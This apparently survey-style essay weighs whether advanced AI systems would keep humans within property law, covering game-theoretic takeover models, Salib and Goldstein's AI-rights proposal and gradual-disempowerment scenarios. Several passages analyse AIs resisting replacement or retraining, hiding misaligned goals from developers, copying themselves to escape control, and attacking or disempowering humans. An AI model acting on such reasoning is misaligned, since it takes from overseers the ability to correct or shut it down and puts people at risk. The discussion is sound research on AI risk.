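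- Property rights only for entities with superhuman ability to coordinate. He replies that even fully rational parties can fail to agree. They may hide what they know, or face a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party cannot bind itself to keep it later. AIs would also differ in how well they coordinate, so the worse ones would have reason to oppose such a rule.
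- Property rights only for AIs, simply because they are AIs. He asks why the line should fall there, when coalitions could include both humans and AIs, or could divide one group of AIs from another. He thinks that denying AIs legal rights would make this line more likely.

He supports his answer on coordination by comparing Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man has none of Amazon's software or legal devices, yet his property is safe. This is good evidence that two parties can share basic property rules even when only one of them can use more advanced ones. It is weaker evidence about AIs, because the ice cream man can vote and lives among millions of people like him who would object if Amazon robbed him.

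### Cooperation that leaves humans out

The main difficulty with all these arguments already appears in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AIs play the game with the payoffs above. A human who cannot retaliate owns something that either AI could take once, for a gain of $h$.

The AIs might punish only cheating between themselves. They would then cooperate whenever $\delta$ was at least 0.5, and either could rob the human at no cost. Or they might treat robbing the human as cheating too. An AI that robbed the human would then expect punishment in any case, so it might as well cheat the other AI in the same round. Its immediate gain would be $T-R+h$, and it would lose $R-P$ in every later round. It does better to leave the human alone if

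$$T-R+h\leq\frac{\delta(R-P)}{1-\delta}.$$

At $\delta=0.9$, this holds as long as $h$ is at most 16. So if the human's property is worth 10, the same two AIs could keep a stable peace with or without protecting the human.

The folk theorem in game theory shows that if players in a repeated game are patient enough, almost any feasible set of average payoffs can be stable, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others worked against it. Humans who can't defend anything they own have no such guaranteed minimum, so the stable outcomes range from humans living comfortably to humans having no property at all. The ability of AIs to cooperate robustly therefore doesn't show that they would include humans.

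Protecting the human also requires the other AI to carry out the punishment. That AI would then lose 2 in every later round, because it would give up cooperation too. It would be tempted to overlook the robbery unless it thought it might be the next victim. The precedent argument would give it that reason to punish if AIs saw their position as similar to the human's.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for his podcast, Daniel Filan doubts that AI systems would keep humans inside a shared law. He argues that property rights are useful because they let people who do valuable work coordinate and invest. If humans did nothing useful, taking their property wouldn't necessarily discourage anyone whose work mattered. AIs could let everyone who was still productive keep their property and exclude everyone else.

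Guive answers that AIs will become obsolete too. An early AI might end up with savings but no useful work to do, the same position as humans before it, so it would not want a rule under which the useless lose everything. Filan points out that this argument relies on AI progress continuing after humans become obsolete, which he finds plausible. AIs that could upgrade themselves forever would have less to fear. Guive asks why humans could not be upgraded as well, but Filan expects this to be harder, because designers can build AIs to be easy to upgrade and nobody designed the human brain.

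They also discuss a case in which the best AIs know they will never be obsolete. These AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40%, and humans do none. If the strong AIs robbed the humans, Guive argues, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages. Filan replies that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Guive thinks the weaker AIs could deter this by threatening to destroy their own computers, since a computer is much easier to wreck than land. Both leave open whether computers would stay that fragile. In this example, strong AIs that robbed humans could face a higher wage bill, which gives them a reason not to do it even if they don't fear for their own property.

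Filan objects that some people worry AIs will treat humans as humans treat pigs, yet most of these people eat pigs anyway. He has the impression that vegetarianism is more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, though still not a majority. Guive replies that pigs do not follow any rule against killing that humans could join, and that most people have never thought about being judged by a more powerful successor, whereas AIs would know from the start that they will have successors. That difference is real, but the people Filan describes also know they may have such successors, and most of them still eat pigs.

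### Entering the law gradually

The best reply to the folk theorem is that which stable outcome the AIs reach can depend on history. Guive expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their abilities are uneven. They can be far better than people at one task and fail at another that people find easy, so for a significant period humans and AIs would need each other. During that time, AIs would find it useful to own things and make contracts under human law. When human labour became obsolete, the AIs would be "stuck with" the property system they had been using.

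On this view, AIs would start out under a law that includes humans, rather than choosing between that law and one that excludes them. Each AI would expect the others to keep following it, so anyone who wanted a different law would have to change all of their expectations at once.

Societies do sometimes make such changes. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night, after years of public preparation. If AIs could agree on a date and a clear new rule, their long habit of obeying the old one might not hold them back much. They could plan the change while humans still had power and carry it out afterwards. The reply is therefore strongest if human and AI property have become so entangled that no clear new rule is available. It also assumes that AIs have property to lose, and they will have none unless the law lets them own it.

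In the interview with Filan, Guive put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Both figures are rough guesses made in conversation. He said the sudden rise of a single AI was a big part of the risk that would remain even with property rights.

### Whether AI systems would need law

*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, questioned whether advanced AIs would value law at all. According to its abstract, general rules are useful to humans because humans can process only so much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law, and other technologies might come to serve the same functions.

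This is a serious problem for Hanson and Guive, since both expect AIs to protect human property as a by-product of protecting a system the AIs need. *Superintelligence and Law*, a paper forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, predicts that AIs will in fact use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with each other and with humans. Bargaining theory gives some support to this. Two AIs that want the same power station have a conflict however well they think, and each may have reasons to hide information or break a promise later. They would need some way to settle it, though they may have no use for rules that exist because people forget things or favour their friends. They might also build a machine to enforce their agreements instead of using a court that is open to humans.

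## The case that the outcome depends on giving AI systems legal rights

Hanson and Guive expect AIs to uphold property law because their own property will depend on it. But today's AIs have no property. Companies own them, keep whatever they earn and can delete them at any time. An AI in that position would lose nothing if property law collapsed, so some writers argue that humans must change the law before they can expect AIs to defend it.

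Salib and Goldstein (2026) make this argument in the most detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They propose giving capable AIs rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property, and sue those who harm them. The purpose is to keep humans safe, and the proposal covers AIs whose goals conflict with human ones. It doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything.

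### Why both sides would attack

The model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by doing anything that stops AIs from pursuing their goals, such as switching them off or retraining them. AIs attack by trying to permanently disempower or destroy humans. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
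|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore AIs, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Because they play this prisoner's dilemma only once, both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

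The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein get this order by assuming that a successful attacker takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of the resources at stake, that attacking is better than defending, and that a war in which both sides attack is the most destructive.

In this model, current law makes humans likely to attack AIs. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would benefit from replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the law lets it do so. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist. If it did, the police and perhaps the army would side with the company, so the AI has a reason to treat humans in general as its opponents. The company's decision to replace its AI therefore endangers everyone, including people who gain nothing from it.

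All this assumes an AI that cares about what happens after it is replaced and thinks it has some chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the situation could be a different game, in which each side would prefer peace if it could trust the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. So the table shows what rights would have to overcome in a bad case, but it is not evidence that humans and AIs are in that case.

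Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because a court could do nothing worse to an AI that already expects humans to switch it off.

### Why a right not to be deleted would not be enough

A more modest reform would forbid companies from deleting AIs or changing their goals, but still let companies make AIs work almost entirely for human purposes. In the model, humans could then exploit AIs instead of destroying them. If the AIs obeyed, they would get 1,500 and humans would get 3,500. The AIs would get only 1,000 by rebelling, so the result would be peace.

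Oddly, the arrangement would protect humans only as long as they kept exploiting AIs. If humans became kinder and let AIs do as they liked, AIs would get 3,000 by remaining peaceful and 5,000 by attacking.

This arrangement is also fragile. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give AIs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving themselves less than 2,999. But humans could get 3,000 by leaving AIs alone, so no payment would make humans prefer exploitation and AIs prefer obedience. And because every gain for AIs is a loss for humans, AIs would have good reason to doubt that humans would keep their promise.

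### How contracts turn one decision into many

Trade is different because it can benefit both sides. Suppose a seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. In Salib and Goldstein's model, if both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3 instead of 1. But if no court will enforce the bargain, the buyer can take the goods without paying, or the seller can take the money without delivering. A successful cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade.

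If the victim can sue, cheating is worth only 2, and both sides do better by keeping the bargain. Property rights let an AI keep what it earns. The right to sue for harm prevents people from forcing an AI into a "bargain" by threatening to destroy it.

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract never to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But they could make ordinary contracts, each small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then do another job for more computing time.

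In the combined model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack is worth 5,000 but ends the game. After $n$ trades, peace has paid better than a successful surprise attack if

$$3n>5{,}000.$$

That takes 1,667 trades. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would do better to keep trading than to attack.

This calculation leaves out impatience. They write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only up to a point. If each trade is worth $\delta$ times as much as the one before it, trading forever is worth

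$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

This exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000. Frequent trade could solve this. In an economy that doubles every month, the two sides would need about 1,155 trades of this size a month to reach 5,000.

A more serious problem is that the model gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whether it attacks on the first day or after a thousand trades, as if attacking wiped out everything it had earned. The article's appendix has a smaller version with three rounds. Two players who trade in every round each earn 4 per round and finish with 12. A player who attacks a peaceful partner finishes with 10, even if it attacks in the last round. But if the attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, it would finish with 18.

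War might destroy some of those earnings, but is very unlikely to destroy all of them. An AI deciding whether to attack should therefore compare the gain from attacking with the value of future trade. Past trade gives it no reason to hold back, except perhaps by making it trust humans more. The argument therefore depends heavily on humans continuing to have something to sell.

### Trust and timing

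Even when trade is valuable, each side must expect the other to remain peaceful. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium in the model with rights, because a player who expects an attack does better to attack too. Let $V$ be the value of long-run trade to an AI, and $p$ the probability it gives to humans remaining peaceful. The AI does better to trade if

$$pV>5{,}000p+1{,}000(1-p),$$

which, when $V$ is above 5,000, means

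$$p>\frac{1{,}000}{V-4{,}000}.$$

If trade is worth 5,001, just above the point where peace becomes the better choice in the model, the AI must be 99.9% sure that humans will also choose peace. At 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant rights early, before AIs are dangerous, and perhaps as soon as AIs can benefit from them. Humans could still force such weak AIs to work for nothing, so choosing to pay them would be a costly signal that humans intend to trade. AIs would learn much less from a promise made later, under threat.

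They also say that humans could override these rights if AIs did something frightening, and that the rights would probably not prevent humans from doing so. This makes granting rights early less risky for humans but less reassuring for AIs. An AI that kept to its contracts might lose its rights because a different AI had attacked someone.

### One AI player and moderate power

Treating AIs as a single player is a large simplification for a non-local takeoff. Salib and Goldstein argue that it may be accurate for the first human-level AI, since millions of copies with the same goal would act as one agent and might draw investment away from rivals. That scenario would be close to a local takeoff.

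Many independent AIs would trade with each other as well as with humans. If they kept the courts running or replaced them, they could attack humans and lose only their trade with humans. But they would have to agree on the attack, and AIs with many human customers might oppose it. The model doesn't include either effect, so it cannot show which would be larger.

The argument also applies only to AIs of moderate power, which might win a war but would risk a lot by starting one. Humans can reliably control weaker AIs, so peace with them doesn't depend on giving them rights. More powerful AIs could defeat humans while losing almost nothing, so rights would not stop them.

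Salib and Goldstein think this middle range is very wide. An AI would leave it only if it could win quickly, using few resources and without damaging anything it wanted, or if it no longer had any use for human work. They suggest that humans could widen the range by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Losing that production would hurt AIs more than humans, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

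Advocates of AI legal rights cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups of humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have had less religious conflict in recent times. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A review of research on countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. These results support the idea that trade gives people a stake in peace, but they don't cover the case that matters most here, in which one group is about to become useless to the other.

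### Whether humans would have work to sell

Humans could sell land and other resources to AIs without working. Salib and Goldstein point out that this would keep the peace only until the resources had been sold. After that, humans would need to offer labour that AIs would pay for. They think humans may remain better than AIs at some physical tasks for a while, though probably not forever, so their long-run case depends on comparative advantage.

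| | Widgets per hour | Reports per hour | Widgets given up for each report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The AI is 100 times faster than the human at making widgets and 20 times faster at writing reports. But the AI gives up 10 widgets for each report it writes, while the human gives up only 2. If the AI buys reports from the human for 5 widgets each, it saves 5 widgets on every report, and the human earns 2.5 widgets an hour instead of the 1 he could have made himself.

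Now suppose that food and shelter cost the human 3 widgets for every hour he works. Both sides still gain from the trade, so it continues, but the human cannot live on what he earns.

The human would need a price of at least 6 widgets a report. The AI would pay up to 10, so he could get that price if reports are scarce. If many humans compete to write them, the price could fall towards 2, where he would do no better by trading than by making widgets. And if he needed more than 5 widgets an hour to survive, no price the AI would accept could support him.

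Even a living wage might not protect him. At 6 widgets a report, the AI gains 2 widgets from each hour he works, but like Freedonia, it might gain more by taking his land.

### What happens if AIs can copy themselves

The AI gives up ten widgets to write a report because it cannot do both jobs at once. A busy lawyer has the same problem, and may hire an accountant to do a tax return that the lawyer could do faster. But an AI can copy itself and have the copy write the reports.

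Suppose the chips and electricity to run another copy of an AI cost 20 widgets an hour. If the copy writes ten reports an hour, each report costs 2 widgets, so no AI would pay a human more than 2 widgets for a report. At that price the human earns 1 widget an hour, which is no more than he could make without trading.

Salib and Goldstein agree that AIs will probably not be short of time. Following the economist Noah Smith, they expect AIs to be short of something else, such as chips. If every available chip in the example already runs an AI that makes 100 widgets an hour, a copy that writes reports must take a chip away from that work. Each report then again means ten fewer widgets, so it is worth hiring the human.

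In one thought experiment, an AI wants only to find prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so any computing time it uses to control repair robots is time it can't use to find more. It might therefore pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. Humans do not need advanced chips to live, so the AI could pay them with things that take it little computing to provide, such as energy or a vaccine formula it had already worked out.

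The argument fails if AIs are short of energy rather than chips. Humans need energy to live, and by assumption an AI would use less of it to do the same work. The AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips again.

That is possible, but making chips takes energy, land and metals, which humans also need. If AIs can build more chip factories, they can relieve a chip shortage by using more of these resources. So human wages look safest in the years before chip production catches up with demand.

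Human work could also become a larger part of the economy as AIs make everything else cheap. During the twentieth century, agriculture and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy as they became more efficient and spending shifted to other sectors. This effect could help people in jobs that AIs did not take over, but it would be weak if buyers readily switched to cheaper AI services. Salib and Goldstein say its size is hard to predict.

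### Arguments for AI rights that need less human labour

Guive's argument relies on AIs' fear of weakening property rights, so it holds even if they do not want human labour. He also expects AI rights to reward companies for solving alignment. A company would have to recover the cost of training an AI from wages that the AI was free to keep. Only an AI that shared its developer's goals would choose to pay the company back, so companies would have a commercial reason to build such AIs. However, companies might earn this reward by building AIs that liked their developers but did not care about humans in general.

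Guive would not give these rights to current systems. He told Filan in episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that they would make sense for AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations. Such AIs could refuse work, earn wages and own the same kinds of property as humans. Humans could still own land and companies, including AI companies, but not the AIs themselves, a change he compared to the end of slavery.

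If lawmakers made this change without paying AI companies, they would be expropriating some of the companies' most valuable property to make property safer. They could reduce that problem by making the change gradually, compensating the companies, or applying the rule only to AIs that had not been built yet.

AI rights might also make AIs more honest. An AI that is too weak to take over the world might have goals its developer did not intend. If the developer would retrain any AI that admitted to such goals, the AI has a reason to hide them. If it could instead work for money and spend it as it liked, even on paperclips, it could be open about what it wanted. This benefit comes while humans are still strong enough to punish theft, so it doesn't require human labour to stay valuable forever.

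But legal rights and income give AIs something to lose, which deters crime only if the police catch them often enough. Suppose a crime would double an AI's wealth, and a court would take everything if the AI were caught. With a 40% chance of getting caught, the AI would end up with 1.2 times its starting wealth on average, so it would do better to commit the crime unless it disliked risk or had more to lose than money. If the chance were above 50%, the crime would make it poorer on average.

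Humans start with the computers, factories and electricity contracts. AIs that rented these under human law could grow faster than AIs that left to build everything themselves, as long as taxes and regulations were not too severe. Many American workers pay large taxes to support retired strangers, but they would look for ways to avoid a 99% rate. If a country made it too difficult for AIs to work legally, the growth might happen somewhere with fewer protections for humans.

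This account fits a non-local takeoff better than Salib and Goldstein's model does, because it starts with thousands of competing firms. It also explains why AIs might join human institutions, but they would have less reason to stay once they owned enough factories, unless by then leaving would damage their contracts with each other.

### Whether rights would speed up the transfer of power

Legal rights would move income from humans to AIs. Suppose AI labor produced 60% of all income. That income would go to the humans who owned the AIs if the AIs had no rights, but if AIs had full rights to their wages, they would keep whatever they didn't pay in tax or give away. They could also reinvest nearly all of it, since they have no children to support and do not need to retire.

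Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used its new wealth to become much stronger, until it no longer feared a war with humans or wanted their labour. Rights would then have delayed a war that humans might have won until they could no longer win it.

They mainly answer that, without rights, such an AI would attack anyway. But this depends on the first table being right. If humans could control the AI for many years without giving it rights, wealth might be what made it dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI that needed only money to threaten humanity would not really be under control, since it could persuade people to help it or copy itself onto other computers. That may be true, but a legal salary would still get it the money faster and more safely.

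Giving AIs legal rights could prevent a war and still lead to a peace agreement that takes most of what humans have. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to get 40% from a war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If AIs became rich enough to have a 90% chance of winning, they would expect 72% from a war and humans would expect 8%. The two sides could still agree on peace, but humans might keep as little as just over 8%.

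To limit AI power, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. They might have to record how they used their computing power and share copies of themselves with regulators. An AI with property could also pay fines, which would be larger for actions that helped it gain power, even if nobody had been harmed yet.

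They also oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, because AIs could quickly outnumber humans and coordinate with their own copies. They would not give AIs strong privacy rights either, since humans would need to know how powerful AIs were. They leave open whether AIs should vote. Foreign companies can often own property and enforce contracts without a vote, and countries that want their business have a reason not to tax them too heavily.

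These duties would work only while humans could detect violations and enforce the rules, and AI wealth would tend to make both harder. One alternative is to withhold property rights until developers can show that an AI shares human values. That avoids giving money to AIs that might misuse it. But if developers could never show this, AIs would have no stake in the law when they became powerful.

### What the law allows now

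Salib and Goldstein describe current law as giving AIs no rights or duties of their own. An AI could not enforce a bargain it made, and its owner could take whatever it earned. American law recognises contracts that software makes automatically, but these bind only the people or companies that use the software.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be held responsible for damage they caused, but the EU did not create one. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that an AI could not be the inventor on a patent, because British patent law requires an inventor to be a natural person.

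At least three US states have acted to prevent AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to AIs, animals and natural features such as rivers. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI in 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further, stating that AIs cannot own property or serve as company directors.

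A company could give an AI some of the same abilities without making it a legal person. The company would own the money and sign the contracts, and its human managers would follow the AI's instructions. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that people could go further in some US states by setting up a limited liability company whose rules required it to follow an AI's decisions, then withdrawing, leaving it with no human members. Other legal scholars dispute that the statutes allow this.

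A trust could work in a similar way. Many people in the United States leave money in trust for the care of a pet, which cannot own money. A human trustee might likewise spend money on computing time for an AI. But the AI could not sue a trustee who ignored it, so someone else would have to enforce the trust.

Developers could use companies and trusts to test whether AIs keep bargains and respond to payment. These arrangements would protect an AI less than the rights Salib and Goldstein propose, because the AI would still be someone's property. A human owner could pay an AI through a company for years and then delete the AI, which would have no claim of its own in court.

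## The case that humans could be shut out without any agreement among AI systems

Hanson, Yudkowsky, and Salib and Goldstein all ask what AIs would choose to do about humans. Humans could also be shut out without anyone choosing it. A company that replaces its human suppliers with AI ones breaks no law and needs nobody's consent. If enough companies did this, humans could end up outside the economy while keeping all their legal rights.

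Hall's prediction that AIs would end up trading only among themselves doesn't require them to agree to exclude humans. According to prhodes, in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, AIs would stop buying things from humans, perhaps including computers, as they learned to make those things themselves.

The faster AIs become, the more a firm gains by removing its last human step. By Amdahl's law, if AIs do a fraction $f$ of a process $n$ times faster than humans, automating the rest makes the whole process faster by a further factor of

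$$n(1-f)+f.$$

If humans do a tenth of the work, this factor is 1.9 when AIs are ten times faster than humans and about 100 when they are a thousand times faster. At the higher speed, the firm loses far more by waiting for the humans, even though they are no worse at their jobs.

The formula measures how long one job takes from start to finish. A firm with many jobs under way can work on others while a human handles one, so human slowness matters most where speed itself wins business, as in negotiating a deal. AIs would also need control of physical production before they could do without humans. Sotala reports Yudkowsky's remark that a group writing better software still depends on outsiders for hardware and electricity.

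### Companies that no longer need people

Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagined companies "controlled by nobody but themselves". It started from the DAO, a leaderless investment fund whose members voted on how to allocate its money, and supposed that AI might one day make a chief executive's decisions.

AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a more detailed scenario. Software firms sell an assistant that recommends business decisions, and managers find they can let it run their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading with each other, until together they can operate without anything from outside the group. They retire their human workers on generous terms and sell humans many cheap goods.

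The cheap goods also protect the companies in court. The test under competition law in the story is whether consumers have suffered, and they are getting bargains. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need.

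Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more pushes in the same direction whoever moves first. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. Shutting down one company or fixing one AI would therefore achieve little.

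The outcome in the story depends on the companies' goals as well as on competition. The companies aim at something like maximum production, and their exact goals are hidden in networks that nobody understands. A company that really pursued its shareholders' interests would have no reason to destroy the air those shareholders breathe, unless most of the damage fell on other people or each company waited for the others to stop.

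### Why economies and states have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument that does not require AIs to seek power or act together. People influence an economy or a state deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because it cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

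In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. People can buy coffee mainly because they earn wages, and farmers and baristas supply it because they want wages too. If AIs did the work, much of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Years of rising wages might be poor evidence that human labour is safe. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive, so wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a similar path, in which wages collapse before AIs have taken over every task. People might also stop training for jobs they expect AIs to take, which would speed up their replacement.

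States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on human soldiers cannot treat their families too badly. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. AI could supply both the revenue and the force, so a government would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it became rich from oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed none of this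 from its citizens.

People might also find it harder to use the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AIs drafted and interpreted most of it, the law could become too complex for anyone to follow without an AI's help. A person might keep the right to sue but be unable to tell when someone had wronged him. Many people already need a lawyer for that, so their ability to use the law would depend largely on whether they could get an AI that acted in their interests.

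### Being priced out of land and energy

A market can leave people without necessities even when nobody steals from them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AIs could outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable for people even while the economy boomed.

The usual reassurance is that a small share of a vastly larger economy would still be plenty. This works for things that AIs can make more of, but it is less convincing for things in fixed supply. Suppose there is a fixed amount of land $L$, total income is $Y$, and the economy as a whole spends a fraction $a$ of its income on renting land. The rent per unit is then $aY/L$. If humans receive a share $h$ of all income and spend a fraction $b$ of it on land, they can rent

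$$\frac{bhY}{aY/L}=\frac{b}{a}\,hL.$$

The share of land humans can buy doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If they receive 1% of all income and spend the same fraction of it on land as everyone else, they get 1% of the land, whether the economy has grown tenfold or a millionfold. If they spend five times as large a fraction, they get about 5%. That might not be enough to feed everyone with present methods, although cheap energy and better technology could greatly reduce the land each person needs.

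People who own land are much better off, because the growth that prices out tenants makes landowners rich. They could still struggle to pay their taxes. If a field's price rose a thousandfold, a 1% annual tax on it would be ten times the field's original price. The owner could probably pay by leasing part of the field to an AI, an option that a tenant with no savings would not have.

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* starts from the same pressure on resources but expects force, rather than the market, to settle who gets them. It argues that property rights eventually give way when someone else could use a resource far more efficiently. Its examples are farmers who drove nomads off their land and English landowners who enclosed land that villagers had used in common.

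The post also tries to answer the precedent argument. It argues that AIs could share improvements with each other, so they would all use resources about equally well and would gain little from robbing one another. Humans could not adopt the same improvements, so robbing them would bring a much larger gain. AIs would therefore not fear that robbing humans would lead to AIs robbing each other. But equal efficiency removes only one motive for theft among AIs, because an AI that took land from an equally efficient one would still have more land.

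### Whether owning things would be enough

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that humans would stop earning wages but argues that some would still own companies, chips and land. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to these human owners. Even if AIs earned wages, they could copy themselves so easily that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

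Davidson sees no competitive reason for AIs to own capital. Someone who tells an AI to make as much money as possible, and never checks on it, can keep up with any rival and still own the proceeds. Competition may explain why humans stop making decisions, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would lose ownership.

One possible cause is the legal change that Guive, Salib and Goldstein recommend. If AIs could keep what they earned, the more successful ones might save, invest and grow despite competition, as successful companies do. Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership as a possible remedy, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A ban on AI ownership would keep income with humans, but it would also remove the stake in property law that Guive thinks would keep AIs peaceful. Which policy is safer depends on whether competition or conflict is the greater danger.

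Davidson expects ownership to become extremely concentrated, so his argument does little to reassure people who own almost nothing. They would rely on tax-funded support or charity, and therefore on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit replied that even owners would depend more on the state. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on enforcement. Kulveit's side answered that a worker who loses his savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

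People would also have to own the right assets. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out much richer. The example suggests that owners could lose influence. It is weaker evidence that they would be unable to feed themselves, since an aristocrat could become far less important and still live very well.

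### Whether AIs that served their users would prevent it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Critch that the problems in stories like his would mostly be solved if each AI served its own user well. A company with such an AI could automate fully and trade as fast as its rivals, but it would use its gains for its shareholders. In Critch's story, shareholders receive nothing from the companies they nominally own, so even they would have wanted AIs that served them better.

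Critch answered that companies will not wait for AIs that are safe for everyone. He expects them to apply a lower standard and deploy an AI once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage. For example, an AI might serve a cement company's shareholders perfectly while polluting a river that none of them drinks from. Christiano thought reasonably aligned AIs would face much the same coordination problems as people do. People have dealt with many such problems through law, so Christiano's reply is strongest while governments are still accountable to the people harmed by the pollution.

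Davidson similarly thinks the most convincing versions of the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* either need misaligned AIs or end with a few humans holding most of the power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AIs is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He argues that only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them in time to make a deal.

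Kulveit doubts that such people really control their institutions. He expects a government's AIs to serve the government, and its leader may serve it more than control it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king, who once had a large say in setting and spending them, now has almost none. A reader objected that British kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way knowing what had happened to those two. On that reading, the example looks more like an ordinary struggle for power than a gradual drift.

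Another reply in the paper's defense was that a ruler might knowingly agree to let his AI take over after a hundred years in return for wealth and power until then. Rulers who refused such bargains could lose to those who accepted them. Davidson thinks this scenario still involves a misaligned AI, because an aligned one would go on serving the ruler's interests. But a ruler who cares little about what happens after a century could get exactly what he asked for, and the harm would fall on everyone born later.

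### Whether people would notice and resist

A gradual loss of power gives people time to respond. Davidson argues that they will understand the problem much better once it begins, and may have powerful AIs to help them solve it. They would also have a strong reason to act if everyone were about to lose everything.

In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics tend to assume some other system will solve the problem. Someone worried about the economy may expect the state to fix it, and someone worried about the state may expect culture to constrain it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture would all need people less at the same time. If the state taxed AI companies to support citizens who had lost their jobs, those citizens would rely on the state for food when it no longer relied on their taxes.

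Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. He expects people to organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811–12 and farm workers did when they attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers who lose jobs to AI are often highly skilled and may organise better than their predecessors did. The European Union's labour protections might also soften the shock, while the Chinese government could restrict AI more directly.

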